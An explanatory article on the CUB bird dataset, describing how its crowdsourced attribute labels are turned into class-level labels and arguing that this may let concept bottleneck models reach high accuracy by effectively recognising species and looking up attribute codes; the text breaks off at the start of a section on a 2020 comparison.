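# Class-level attribute labels in the CUB birds benchmark and the accuracy of concept bottleneck models

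## Bird species, attribute labels and concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. It first predicts concepts, which are attributes of the image that people have words for, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak". It then predicts the label from those concepts alone, and this restriction is the bottleneck. Unlike an ordinary neural network, a CBM lets a person inspect the concepts behind a prediction and correct any that are wrong.

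Researchers most often test concept bottleneck models (CBMs) on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of bird photographs, each labeled with a species name and many attributes. CBMs have done well on CUB, but some researchers now doubt that the attributes explain this performance, and suspect that it comes from how the field prepares the attribute labels before training.

### The photographs and their labels

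Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) presented CUB in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* as an enlarged version of an earlier set, with about twice as many pictures per species. CUB holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The team took the species names from an online field guide and collected candidate pictures through Flickr's image search. Several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then checked each picture. Most species have 60 photographs. The official split, distributed with the TensorFlow machine-learning library, puts 5,994 photographs in the training set and 5,794 in the test set, or about 30 per species in each.

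The task is hard for people too. Some pairs of species, including many sparrows, look nearly identical even to expert birdwatchers, and pictures of a single species vary a lot in lighting, background and pose.

The attributes are the part of CUB of most interest for concept research. Wah and colleagues drew up 28 groups of them from an online tool for identifying birds. Each group is like a multiple-choice question. Belly colour, for instance, has 15 possible answers. Each possible answer counts as one yes/no attribute, for a total of 312 across all the groups. Most describe the colour, pattern or shape of one body part, but a few, such as size and primary colour, describe the whole bird.

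Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a single crowdworker answered these questions for each photograph. The answers are the per-image labels. The README of *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* documents the format of the raw files. Each answer takes up one line with five entries: the photograph number, the attribute number, a 1 or 0 for present or absent, a certainty code, and the time the worker spent in seconds. At 312 lines per photograph, that comes to about 3.7 million lines.

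The certainty code runs from 1 to 4, where 1 means that the worker could not see the feature, 2 is a guess, 3 is "probably" and 4 is "definitely". According to Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, workers gave one certainty rating per group of attributes rather than rating all 312 attributes separately. A worker who was sure that a wing was dark but unsure whether it was black or brown therefore could not record that. Each attribute is also marked only as present or absent, so a 0 for "red leg" can mean either that the legs were another colour or that they were out of view. Only the certainty code helps to tell the two apart.

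The files also include a table of 200 species by 312 attributes, giving the percentage of the time that people judged each attribute present in each species. Most CBMs train on class-level labels, which are made in a similar way. A majority vote within each species decides each attribute, and every photograph of that species gets the same labels.

Five workers marked the positions of body parts in each photograph, whereas only one worker judged each attribute. The workers clicked on 15 parts: the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail and throat, plus the left and right eye, leg and wing. The dataset records the median of their clicks and whether each part is visible. Researchers have since used these keypoints to check whether a model's score for a wing attribute depends on the part of the picture that shows the wing.

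Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large collection of labelled pictures on which many image networks train first. Such a network may already have trained on some of the test photographs. CBMs and the ordinary networks they are compared with usually both start from ImageNet training, so the overlap probably inflates the measured accuracy of both. This is more of a problem for the absolute accuracies than for the gap between them.

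### What a concept bottleneck model is

The idea behind concept bottleneck models dates back to at least 2009, when researchers had already built systems that recognised faces and animals by first predicting named attributes. Neural networks trained to predict labels directly from pixels soon overtook them, which left the impression that a system could not be both accurate and explainable in human terms. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) returned to the idea with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and gave it its current form.

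Here x is the image, c is its list of k concept labels (zeros and ones on CUB), and y is the species. A CBM consists of a concept predictor g, which turns the image into k predicted concepts, and a label predictor f, which turns those k numbers into a species, so the whole model is f(g(x)). Since f has no other input, two photographs with identical predicted concepts must get the same species, however different they look. CBMs are usually compared with a black-box baseline, a network that learns to predict y from x with no concept constraint.

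Turning an existing network into a CBM takes little work. Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to k units, one per concept, and add a loss term that trains each unit to predict its concept label. Attribute labels are needed only for training, because the model predicts the concepts itself at test time.

Task accuracy is the share of test images for which f(g(x)) is the right species. Concept accuracy is the share of image-attribute pairs that g(x) gets right. CUB has 5,794 test photographs and CBM researchers usually keep 112 attributes, which makes almost 650,000 pairs.

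Concept accuracy is only meaningful relative to a stated set of labels. If a duck's orange legs are under water, a prediction of "no orange legs" may be right by the per-image label and wrong by the class-level one. Positive labels are also rare, and Koh and colleagues count about one for every nine negatives on average. A model that answered "no" to every question would therefore score fairly well while providing no information about the bird, so they give positive labels extra weight in the training loss. They add that a model can also reach high concept accuracy through spurious correlations if the evaluation images share them.

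### Three ways to train it

Training needs two loss functions. Lc measures how far the predicted concepts are from the concept labels, summed over the k concepts, and Ly measures how far the predicted species is from the true one. Each sum below runs over the training photographs.

| Training | Concept predictor g | Label predictor f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | minimises Σ Lc(g(x), c) | minimises Σ Ly(f(c), y) |
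| Sequential | minimises Σ Lc(g(x), c) | afterwards minimises Σ Ly(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed |
| Joint | minimises Σ [Ly(f(g(x)), y) + λ Lc(g(x), c)] | minimises the same sum, together with g |

In independent training, the label predictor f learns from the true concept labels, but at test time it gets predicted concepts, including their errors. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training f on the output of g. If g regularly confuses red bellies with reddish-brown ones, f can learn to put less weight on the difference.

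Joint training also uses the species loss to train the concept predictor, so the concept scores can move away from the attribute labels wherever this helps to identify the species. The positive number λ sets how heavily training penalizes such departures. As λ goes to zero, the concept labels stop affecting training, and the model becomes an ordinary network with a middle layer of k units. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

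For yes/no concepts, g outputs a logit, a number of any size that the sigmoid function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint models, f works directly on the logits. A logit's exact value can carry more than a yes or a no, including information about the species that the concept's name does not cover, which researchers call leakage.

### One photograph, from pixels to species

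Suppose the photograph shows a crow on a branch with its tail behind some leaves. Koh and colleagues crop the centre of the picture and scale it to 299 by 299 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so x is a list of about 268,000 numbers.

Their concept predictor is Inception-v3, a standard image-recognition network pretrained on ImageNet, which they train further on the bird images. It outputs 112 logits, one for each attribute kept after preprocessing. For example, if "black wing" gets a logit of 2 and "red wing" a logit of −3 (invented numbers), the sigmoid function gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.05, so the model predicts that "black wing" is present and "red wing" is absent. The network also scores the tail attributes, although the tail is hidden, because its output layer has no option for "cannot tell".

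The label predictor is a single linear layer with one weight for every pair of concept and species, 22,400 in all. For each of the 200 species, it computes a weighted sum of the 112 concept scores, and it predicts the species with the largest sum. A high score for "black wing" should raise the sums for crows and blackbirds and lower the sum for a cardinal, whose wings are red. The layer's only input is the concept scores, so anyone can use the scores and weights to work out exactly why it predicted a crow.

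The first step is much less transparent. Nothing in the design ties the "black wing" score to the pixels of the wing. Inception-v3 computes all the scores from features that can depend on most of the picture, so any pattern that appears with black wings in the training photographs can raise the "black wing" score.

Suppose the model misidentifies the crow and a birdwatcher notices a mistaken concept. In a test-time intervention, she replaces the predicted value with the true one, and the model recomputes the species from the corrected list. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give the example of a black bird with a black beak, where changing only its size from "medium" to "large" may switch the prediction from crow to raven. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the "true" values come from the dataset's labels instead of a birdwatcher, so any peculiarity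 of the labels carries over into the interventions.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also proposed the most prominent variant of the CBM, the concept embedding model (CEM), for tasks where the named concepts do not cover everything that the label depends on. For each concept, a CEM computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent". It then passes the label predictor p times the first vector plus (1 − p) times the second, where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. With vectors of 16 numbers, the size that Saralajew and colleagues use, the label predictor gets 1,792 numbers for 112 concepts, but only the 112 probabilities used to compute them correspond to named concepts that a person can check.

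### Why the good results are puzzling

Predicting species only from a list of human-named attributes ought to reduce accuracy. The list replaces an image's 268,000 pixel values with 112 numbers and loses any difference between species that it doesn't include. For two similar sparrows, the deciding feature could easily be a faint streak that isn't on the list. An ordinary network can use any regularity in the pixels.

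A concept bottleneck need not reduce accuracy, since attribute labels are also extra information to learn from. Koh and colleagues sketch a simplified linear case in which the independent bottleneck model has less excess error than the direct one as the training data grow. The advantage is large when there are far fewer concepts than input dimensions and the concept labels are less noisy than the target, but very noisy concepts reduce it to almost nothing. The raw CUB attribute labels seem noisier than the species names, as Wah and colleagues warned in 2011 that the attribute answers would contain more error and subjectivity.

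Koh and colleagues reported that their best CBM was nearly as accurate as the black-box baseline on CUB, but they trained it on class-level labels, which may explain the result. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* argues this at length. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) makes a related argument about another way of tying concepts to classes. When a concept counts as present only in images of one class, learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the class. Koh and colleagues had a sensible reason to set the labels by vote within each class, because a single crowdworker with no training in birds makes mistakes. It is still disputed how much of the accuracy comes from removing those mistakes and how much comes from labels that identify the species regardless of what the photograph shows.

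## How 312 crowdsourced attributes become 112 class-level labels

Koh and colleagues first convert CUB's per-image labels into class-level labels by taking a majority vote on each attribute within each species. They then drop every attribute that the vote marks as present in fewer than 10 species, which leaves 112 of the original 312.

### Why they did not use the raw answers

The vote is meant to reduce noise in the labels. Each photograph was labelled by a single worker who was not a birding expert, and some attributes are hard to tell apart. For example, some workers might label a species' belly red while others label it rufous, a reddish brown.

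In the same paper, Koh and colleagues also train CBMs on knee x-rays, where concepts such as bone spurs are labeled for each knee, so two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different labels. Most of those concepts were also judged by only one reader per x-ray, but the readers were radiologists. So the problem with the CUB answers was probably the workers' lack of expertise and the overlapping attributes, more than having only one opinion per photograph.

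### The vote

For each species and each attribute, take the photographs of that species and count how many have the attribute marked as present. The rule is

m(s, j) = 1 if more than half of the voting photographs of species s have attribute j marked present, and 0 otherwise.

Every photograph of species s then gets the values m(s, j) in place of the answers annotators gave for it. In Koh and colleagues' example, if more than 50% of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings".

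The vote runs separately for each attribute, so even the most common belly colour can be labelled 0. If 13 of 30 workers call a belly red, 12 call it rufous and 5 call it orange, no colour has a majority, and the species ends up with no belly colour in its labels. The vote is good at removing occasional slips, but it settles a disagreement between red and rufous only if one of them has a majority.

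After the vote, a photograph's attribute labels depend only on its species, so a network that recognises the species could in principle infer every label. The vote reduces 3.7 million answers to a table of 200 species by 312 attributes, and the filter cuts this to 200 by 112, or 22,400 entries. Each row of the smaller table is a species code, the list of 112 zeros and ones that every photograph of the species shares.

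The class-level labels depend on which photographs are included in the vote. Koh and colleagues describe the shared labels as an assumption about birds "in the training data", which suggests that only training photographs are included. They also hold out 20% of the official training set for validation. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reuses this split and reports 4,796 training, 1,198 validation and 5,794 test photographs. The vote would therefore use about 24 photographs per species without the validation photographs and about 30 with them.

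The test photographs get class-level labels as well. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) state in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that after this preprocessing, all images of a class have the same concept values. Koh and colleagues also use the class-level labels as the "true" values when they correct concepts on test photographs. Concept accuracy on the test set therefore measures agreement with the class-level labels, which differ from what a worker saw in the photograph for roughly one image-attribute pair in five, according to Saralajew and colleagues.

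Koh and colleagues do not say in the paper how the vote handles answers from workers who could not see the feature. This could make a large difference for legs and tails. Suppose the legs are visible in 14 of 30 photographs, and all 14 workers mark them as black. If the other 16 answers count as "not black", the vote is 16 to 14 against black legs. If those answers do not count, the vote for black legs is unanimous.

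The paper does not mention ties either. Under the "more than 50%" rule a tie would mean "absent", but Koh and colleagues give that figure only in their crow example. Ties are rare when most workers agree. But when workers mark an attribute half of the time, 30 voters split 15 to 15 in about 14% of cases, so the tie rule would decide a fair number of contested labels.

### An example with 30 photographs

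Majority voting can correct errors in the per-image labels. Suppose a species has black wings, but each worker marks "black wing" only 70% of the time because of bad light, odd angles or carelessness. The per-image label is then wrong in 30% of the photographs. If 30 workers vote and their errors are independent, the chance that at least 16 mark the attribute is about 98%. With 24 workers, the chance of a majority is about 97%.

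The vote also removes most false positives. If workers wrongly mark an absent attribute 30% of the time, a majority of 30 votes will be wrong in about 0.6% of cases.

Voting is less reliable when the marking rate is near one half. An attribute that workers mark 60% of the time wins the vote in about 82% of cases, and one that they mark 40% of the time still wins in about 10%. For these attributes, the species label depends partly on which photographs were in the sample, and the vote then copies that label to every photograph of the species. Voting also doesn't correct mistakes that most workers share. If most people call a buff belly white, every photograph of the species will be labeled white.

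Even if every worker labels correctly, the vote can replace correct labels with wrong ones when birds of the same species look different. In red-winged blackbirds, one of the 200 species, males are mostly black and females are brown with streaks. If 12 of the 30 photographs show females, "striped breast" gets at most 12 votes and falls short of a majority. All 12 of those photographs then carry the label "no striped breast", although the streaks are plain to see.

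Worker errors and differences between birds can also combine. Suppose the 18 males all have black breasts, workers mark this 70% of the time, and nobody marks it on a female. The expected number of votes for a black breast is 12.6, and the chance of reaching 16 is only about 6%. The species would usually be labeled with neither the female's striped breast nor the male's black one, although 60% of the photographs show a black breast.

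### The filter

After the vote, the filter keeps an attribute only if it is present in at least 10 of the 200 species. Because the filter counts species instead of photographs, it can remove a common attribute and keep a rarer one. If workers mark an attribute in exactly 12 of the 30 photographs of every species, it appears in 40% of the photographs but loses the vote in all 200 species, so the filter removes it. An attribute that workers mark on every photograph of ten species, and nowhere else, stays even though it covers only 5% of the photographs.

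For CUB, Koh and colleagues say only that the removed attributes are "too sparse". They give more detail for the x-rays, where they dropped 8 of 18 concepts because these had too few positive examples for the model to predict accurately, and including them made the predictions of arthritis grade worse. Shin and colleagues apply this explanation to the birds. The cutoffs are also similar, since ten species are 5% of 200, and the x-ray rule removes any concept that is absent in at least 95% of the training data.

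The explanation is plausible for CUB. An attribute present in ten species has about 240 positive examples among the 4,796 training photographs, while one present in a single species has about 24. It would be hard to learn "pink legs" from 24 photographs of one species without learning to recognise that species instead.

Some of the removed attributes help to tell species apart. For example, the filter removes an attribute voted present in exactly nine species, even though that attribute separates those nine from the other 191, perhaps perfectly. Removing an attribute voted present in no species loses no information, since its column in the table is all zeros.

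PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, part of a software library for concept-based models, contains the full list of attributes and the positions of the 112 that remain. They fall into these groups:

| Group | Options before | Attributes kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour of wing, upperparts, underparts, back, breast, nape and belly, and primary colour | 15 each | brown, grey, yellow, black, white, buff |
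| Colour of crown and forehead | 15 each | blue, brown, grey, yellow, black, white |
| Colour of upper tail and under tail | 15 each | brown, grey, black, white, buff |
| Throat colour | 15 | grey, yellow, black, white, buff |
| Colour of legs and bill | 15 each | grey, black, buff |
| Eye colour | 14 | black |
| Pattern of breast, back and tail | 4 each | solid, striped, multi-coloured |
| Wing pattern | 4 | solid, spotted, striped, multi-coloured |
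| Belly pattern | 4 | solid |
| Bill shape | 9 | dagger, hooked seabird, all-purpose, cone |
| Bill length | 3 | same as head, shorter than head |
| Head pattern | 11 | eyebrow, plain |
| Wing shape | 5 | rounded, pointed |
| Tail shape | 6 | notched |
| Size | 5 | very small, small, medium |
| Body shape | 14 | duck-like, perching-like |

All 28 groups keep at least one attribute, but the filter removes more from some than from others. Colour attributes make up 82 of the 112, and most of these are the same six colours repeated for different parts of the body. Eight of the 15 colours are removed entirely: red, rufous, orange, pink, purple, green, olive and iridescent. These include both colours in Koh and colleagues' example of worker disagreement. A real CBM with these 112 attributes also has no "red wing" score like the one in the earlier crow example. It has to recognise a cardinal from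 its other attributes and from the absence of the remaining colours.

The size group has a similar problem because "large" and "very large" were both removed. A large bird has 0 for "very small", "small" and "medium", and so does a species whose size the workers could not agree on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the example of turning a crow into a raven by changing its size from "medium" to "large", which with these labels would mean only switching "medium" off.

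Some distinctive body shapes were dropped because too few species were labeled with them. The dataset has four hummingbird species, so "hummingbird-like" would also have had to be the label for six other species to be kept. "Gull-like" was dropped too, although eight species have "gull" in their names.

The vote and the filter are separate choices, and either could be used without the other. The filter could run on the voted table just to select the 112 attributes, while each photograph kept its own answers for them. The labels would be as easy or hard to read off the photograph as before, but they would no longer be fixed by the species, because only the vote makes them so.

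### The exceptions that the authors admit

Koh and colleagues call the shared labels an approximation that is "mostly true for this dataset". The exceptions they name are occlusion, differences between the sexes, and differences between young and adult birds.

Occlusion makes a class-level label wrong only as a description of the picture. If leaves hide a crow's tail, "black tail" is still true of the crow. When a female differs from the male, or a young bird from an adult, the label can be wrong about the bird itself. For example, "black breast" is false of female red-winged blackbirds.

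Shin and colleagues found a case of the second kind in CUB. Most photographs of the black tern show black underparts, but a minority show white ones. The vote labels all of them as having black underparts. The model then tends to predict black underparts for the white-bellied birds too, which leads it to the right species. If someone looks at the photograph and corrects "black" to "white", the model may get the species wrong. Shin and colleagues worry about the same effect in data on people, where the minority within a class could be an ethnic group.

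Koh and colleagues use CUB's visibility information only when they correct concepts at test time, not in training. They set any concept that is not visible in the test photograph to 0, whatever its class-level label, to avoid the unrealistic case of a person correcting a concept about a part that nobody can see.

Shin and colleagues tested a drawback of this allowance using only test photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so interventions should have changed nothing. As they intervened on more concepts with the zeroing rule, the error rate climbed to more than seven times its starting level. This happened because the label predictor had learned from species codes, in which a black tern has black wings in every photograph. It therefore takes a 0 for "black wing" to mean that the wings are another colour, when they are actually out of view. So visibility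 information, which would be useful with per-image labels, does harm with class-level ones.

Koh and colleagues warn that their intervention results are optimistic because they assume that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species share the same concept values.

### How the processed labels became the default

Koh and colleagues released their code on GitHub, and later groups mostly reused their labels rather than starting from the raw answers. Chauhan and colleagues use the "denoised version" of CUB, along with the 2020 split into training and validation photographs. Shin and colleagues repeat both the vote and the filter, citing earlier work, though they later criticise the vote. The word "denoised" is only partly accurate, since the vote removes real differences between individual birds along with the workers' mistakes.

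The class-level labels are also used outside bottleneck models. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to explain an ordinary network by ranking concepts by their importance to a prediction. Its test on CUB uses the same preprocessing and counts a ranking as good if the top concepts have positive labels. The test therefore evaluates explanations of single photographs against labels for the whole species, including photographs in which some of the labeled features may be hidden.

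Users of PyTorch Concepts can easily miss this choice, because its loader downloads finished training, validation and test files from the code repository for concept embedding models (CEMs). According to a comment in the code, the programmer could not find these files in the original CBM repository. The files are in a folder called "class_attr_data_10", where the 10 presumably refers to the ten-species cutoff. They still contain file paths from the 2020 team's computer cluster, which the loader replaces with paths on the user's machine.

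For each photograph, the loader reads the file path, the species and 112 attribute labels. The same function also downloads the original CUB archive from Caltech for the pictures, but the concept labels come from the processed files. A researcher who loads CUB this way gets class-level labels without running the vote, and might not notice that a vote produced them.

The abstract of *SUB*, a benchmark of altered bird images presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, describes training CBMs on class-level annotations as "common practice". Saralajew and colleagues write that CBM evaluations in practice rely on the version that Koh and colleagues introduced. Using the same files makes CBMs easier to compare, but any distortion in the labels affects nearly all the published results.

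## Why class-level labels could make the bottleneck free

Any black-box network that recognises bird species from photographs can become a concept bottleneck model (CBM) without learning anything about wings or beaks. The concept predictor uses the network to predict the species, then outputs that species' row in the 200-by-112 label table as the predicted concepts. The label predictor outputs the species that matches this row. This is a CBM because the final answer depends on the picture only through 112 numbers with attribute names. Its task accuracy is exactly that of the original network.

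Saralajew and colleagues describe the first half of this procedure, in which the predicted species is the key to a lookup table, so "lookup model" seems a fair name for the whole. The argument that it loses nothing has three premises:

1. The species fixes every attribute label.
2. No two species have the same code.
3. Some network recognises the species from the picture with accuracy a.

It follows that some CBM also has task accuracy a.

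Let Y be the species and C the list of 112 labels. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the species, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. H(C|Y) is the uncertainty about the labels that remains when the species is known. It is above zero with per-image labels, but the majority vote makes it zero. If every species has a different code, H(Y|C) = 0 as well, and the labels carry the same information as the species name.

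Recovering the species from the code takes only a single linear layer, which is what Koh and colleagues use. Let c be the list of predicted concepts and m(s, j) the table entry for species s and attribute j. Give species s the score

Σj (2m(s, j) − 1)(2cj − 1).

Each attribute adds 1 to the score of species s if c agrees with the code of s and subtracts 1 if it doesn't, so the score is 112 minus twice the number of disagreements. If c is the code of one species, that species scores 112 and all others score at most 110. The formula expands to a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant for each species.

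### Room in the concept layer

Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log2(200) bits, or about 7.6. Eight yes/no answers could be enough, since they allow 256 combinations, while 112 answers allow about 5 × 10^33. Class-level labels contain at most 7.6 bits in total for each photograph, however many attributes are on the list.

The width of the layer is not much of a constraint either. Koh and colleagues' black-box baseline had an error rate of 17.5% when trained with a 112-unit layer in the middle and 17.3% without it. So if a bottleneck lowers accuracy on CUB, the loss has to come from the concept labels and how the model trains on them. A network that identifies the species correctly can also predict its class-level labels perfectly.

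In the 1990s, Dietterich and Bakiri deliberately used codes like these for classification. In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, they gave each class its own string of zeros and ones and trained one yes/no predictor for each position. They assigned a new case to the class whose string differed from the predictions in the fewest positions, a measure called Hamming distance. This often gave better accuracy than predicting the class directly. A CBM trained on class-level labels has the same structure, except that its positions have names like "black wing". Its concept training can be seen as species classification with an unusual output format, so it would not be very surprising if it worked about as well as predicting the species directly.

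### The concept accuracy of a lookup model

The lookup model also does well on concept accuracy, as long as the test labels are class-level too. When it gets the species right, which happens with probability a, all 112 concepts match the labels. When it gets the species wrong, it outputs the code of another species. Let d be the average number of attributes that differ between the true species and the wrongly predicted one. Then

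concept accuracy = a + (1 − a)(1 − d/112) = 1 − (1 − a)d/112.

With a = 0.825, the accuracy of the black-box baseline, and an illustrative d = 20, this is 96.9%. The table gives the result for other values.

| Task accuracy a | d = 6 | d = 10 | d = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 82.5% | 99.1% | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| 50% | 97.3% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| 0.5% (random guessing) | 94.7% | 91.1% | 82.2% |

Even a model that guesses the species at random gets most concepts "right", although its guesses would pair less similar birds than a good classifier's mistakes do, and so have a larger d. A concept accuracy in the high nineties is therefore no evidence that a model recognises attributes. The workers' own answers would score only about 82% by this measure. Some of the shortfall is worker error, so a careful observer would probably score higher, but she would still lose points for every part she couldn't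 see.

The right value of d is uncertain. Species that a network confuses tend to look alike, which should make d small. For a user study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) picked three attributes that point to Le Conte's sparrow and three that point to the Savannah sparrow, so even these two species probably differ in at least six attributes. But Koh and colleagues' jointly trained CBM gets 19.9% of species and 3.1% of concepts wrong, and a lookup model would need a d of about 17 to match those error rates.

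Anyone who has the model's mistakes and the table of codes can compute d directly. If a trained CBM makes more concept errors than the formula then predicts, the extra errors must come from something other than mistaking the species, so the model isn't a pure lookup.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, count a photograph as correct only if all 112 concepts are right. For a lookup model with distinct codes, this accuracy equals task accuracy, because a wrong species always brings at least one wrong attribute. Their best concept predictor gets every concept right on 81.4% of test photographs and the species right on 81.7%, which is another hint that it may work like a lookup model.

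This model predicts the attributes one after another, using the picture and its earlier predictions. Once the early predictions fit only one species, the later ones follow from the table, so the model could complete a species code without explicitly predicting the species. A lookup would produce the match between 81.4% and 81.7%, but so could a model that recognised all the attributes in clear photographs and failed on blurry ones.

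The ordinary CBMs in the same comparison also make concept errors that are concentrated in some of the photographs. If a model got each attribute wrong 3% of the time, independently, it would get all 112 right on only about 3% of photographs. Havasi and colleagues' independent and sequential models get all 112 right on 48.1% and 46.1%. Both species mix-ups and hard photographs would produce this pattern.

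### Whether all 200 codes differ

If two species shared a code, no label predictor could use correct concepts to distinguish them, so the bottleneck would reduce accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues, who use the same 112 attributes as the 2020 work, write that each species has a unique code. An experiment by Shin and colleagues supports this claim. When they replace every predicted concept with its class-level label, the species error on CUB falls to 0%. If two species had the same code, the model would always give them the same prediction. It would then misclassify all of the roughly 29 test photographs of one of them, and the error could not fall below 0.5%. The same replacement leaves about 29% error on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images, so 0% is not guaranteed.

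*Explain me how you do it*, a poster by Fernandes Salgado from the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, seems to contradict this. Fernandes Salgado shows the groove-billed ani, Brewer's blackbird and the shiny cowbird, which all have black wings and black bills, and writes that CUB has no concepts that distinguish them. An ordinary network still reaches an accuracy of 0.80, so visible differences must exist, such as the ani's unusual bill.

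The two claims are probably compatible. Fernandes Salgado doesn't specify whether he used all 312 attributes or the 112, and he tests for robustness, separating two species only if some concept appears frequently in one and is implausible for the other. Species codes can differ on much weaker grounds. If workers mark "solid breast" on 16 of 30 photographs of one species and 14 of 30 of another, the majority vote turns this small difference into a 1 and a 0. The codes are then distinct, although the attribute hardly helps to tell the birds apart in a photograph.

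A few shared codes would barely weaken the argument. If 200 equally common species have D distinct codes, the best possible accuracy from correct codes is D/200. If the ani, the blackbird and the cowbird shared one code and all other codes were unique, D would be 198 and the limit would be 99%.

It's still better to check that the 200 CUB classes have distinct codes than to assume it. Dietterich and Bakiri illustrate their method with a six-position code for handwritten digits, with positions such as "contains vertical line", and describe each row as distinct. In the printed table, however, 0 and 8 have the same code, because the only feature listed for either is a closed curve. The processed CUB files are public, and a few lines of code would count the distinct codes.

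The distance between codes also matters. If the two closest codes differ in δ positions, choosing the nearest code can correct up to (δ − 1)/2 wrong positions, rounded down. Dietterich and Bakiri warn that codes whose positions have meanings people understand tend to have a low minimum distance, and their codes for the digits 4 and 5 differ in only one position. A lookup model always outputs a complete code, so error correction matters only for a model that predicts each attribute separately, where one wrong attribute could produce another species' code. Shin and colleagues measured a 25% increase in task error from a single wrong concept, though photographs with a concept error are probably harder in other ways too. Training a CBM to predict species may therefore favour concept scores that agree with one another over scores that each depend on the relevant part of the bird.

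Distinct codes also explain why Havasi and colleagues describe the CUB concepts as complete. Their completeness score divides the information that the concepts carry about the label by the information that the concepts and the image carry about it together, so it equals 1 when the image adds nothing. With class-level labels and distinct codes, the score must be 1 whatever the attributes are, because the code alone determines the species. They also observe that a concept can help predict the species without being visible in the photograph, as when the colour of a hidden belly identifies the bird. This happens because the vote fills in the belly colour from other photographs.

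### From a possible lookup to an actual one

So far the argument shows only that a CBM could work this way. Whether trained networks do is an empirical question, but the form of the concept loss gives some guidance. For a yes/no label, the usual loss is smallest when the score equals the probability that the label is 1, given the picture. Leaving aside the extra weight on positive labels, and because the species fixes the label, the ideal score for attribute j is

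P(cj = 1 | x) = Σs P(species s | x) m(s, j).

An ideal network's concept scores are the lookup table's entries averaged over the species that the bird could be. If the picture leaves a 70% chance of a crow and a 30% chance of a raven, an attribute that only the crow's code includes should get a score of 0.7. The network would output this score whether it recognised the attribute or the species. Concept accuracy therefore can't show which it recognised, even in principle, and the only way to find out is to test which pixels drive the score.

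Real training falls short of the ideal and may well favour genuine attribute recognition in easy cases. An attribute that 60 species share has about 1,440 training photographs, and learning one patch of colour from them is probably simpler than learning 60 species from 24 photographs each. When leaves hide a bird's tail, a network can match the tail's label only by inferring it from the rest of the scene. The likely outcome is a mixture of recognition and lookup that varies by attribute. A 2020 result also counts against a pure lookup. When Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds behind the birds, their CBMs lost less accuracy than the black-box baseline, whereas a lookup built on that baseline would have lost as much as it did.

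A good argument for class-level labels is that birds of a species share most of their attributes, which is why field guides can list attributes by species. For species with little variation, the species Y almost determines the attributes C, so H(C|Y) is close to 0. For these species, the class-level label is more accurate than the image-level one.

Many class-level labels are correct, but the lookup argument doesn't depend on the labels being wrong. If ten ornithologists had annotated every photograph, the labels would still hardly vary within most species, and a model could still reach high concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its attributes. If the score for "black tail" comes from recognising a crow, the black tail can't also be the reason for the answer "crow". This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a description of the bird, but it makes the explanation circular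 for someone who wants to check the model's reasoning. For species such as the red-winged blackbird, the shared label is also false of the females.

Koh and colleagues' x-ray experiment gives the defenders some support. The concept labels there vary within an arthritis grade, so no grade has a fixed code, yet the CBMs performed as well as the black-box network. A bottleneck can evidently do this without class-level labels. Radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade, though, so the concepts come close to defining the label, unlike the colour of a bird's nape.

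### Why rounding the scores does not help

Researchers who worry about leakage often restrict the label predictor to hard concepts, which are zeros and ones. Havasi and colleagues explain why with an animal classifier that has only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts can't separate them. But a network can score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs, and the label predictor can use the difference. Hard concepts prevent this because both animals then have the code 1, 1.

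The method works in that example because cats and dogs have the same code. Bird species have different codes, so the species information is in the pattern of zeros and ones, and rounding can't remove it. Suppose a concept predictor outputs the ideal scores from the formula above, with a 60% probability for crow. Every attribute in the crow's code gets a score of at least 0.6 and every other attribute gets at most 0.4, so rounding at 0.5 gives exactly the crow's code. The same holds whenever one species has a probability above 0.5. If none does, rounding can produce a mixture that matches no species, and some information is lost on these photographs.

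Saralajew and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from the concept scores of trained models, then repeated this with rounded scores. With class-level labels, rounding lowered the classifier's accuracy from 69.0% to 68.5% for a jointly trained CBM and from 69.7% to 69.5% for a CEM. With per-image labels, the drops were much larger, from 57.2% to 52.1% for the CBM and from 52.2% to 38.8% for the CEM.

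They also decoded the CEM trained on class-level labels with Dietterich and Bakiri's method, rounding its scores and choosing the species with the nearest code. This gave the right species for 70.5% of the test photographs. On average, the rounded scores differed from the nearest species code in about four of the 112 positions.

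## The 2020 comparison with black-box networks

Class-level labels make it possible to add a concept bottleneck without losing accuracy, but the first CBMs trained on them did lose some. Koh and colleagues trained three CBMs on CUB, one for each training method, and three networks without a concept bottleneck, then compared the errors of all six on the test photographs.

### The setup

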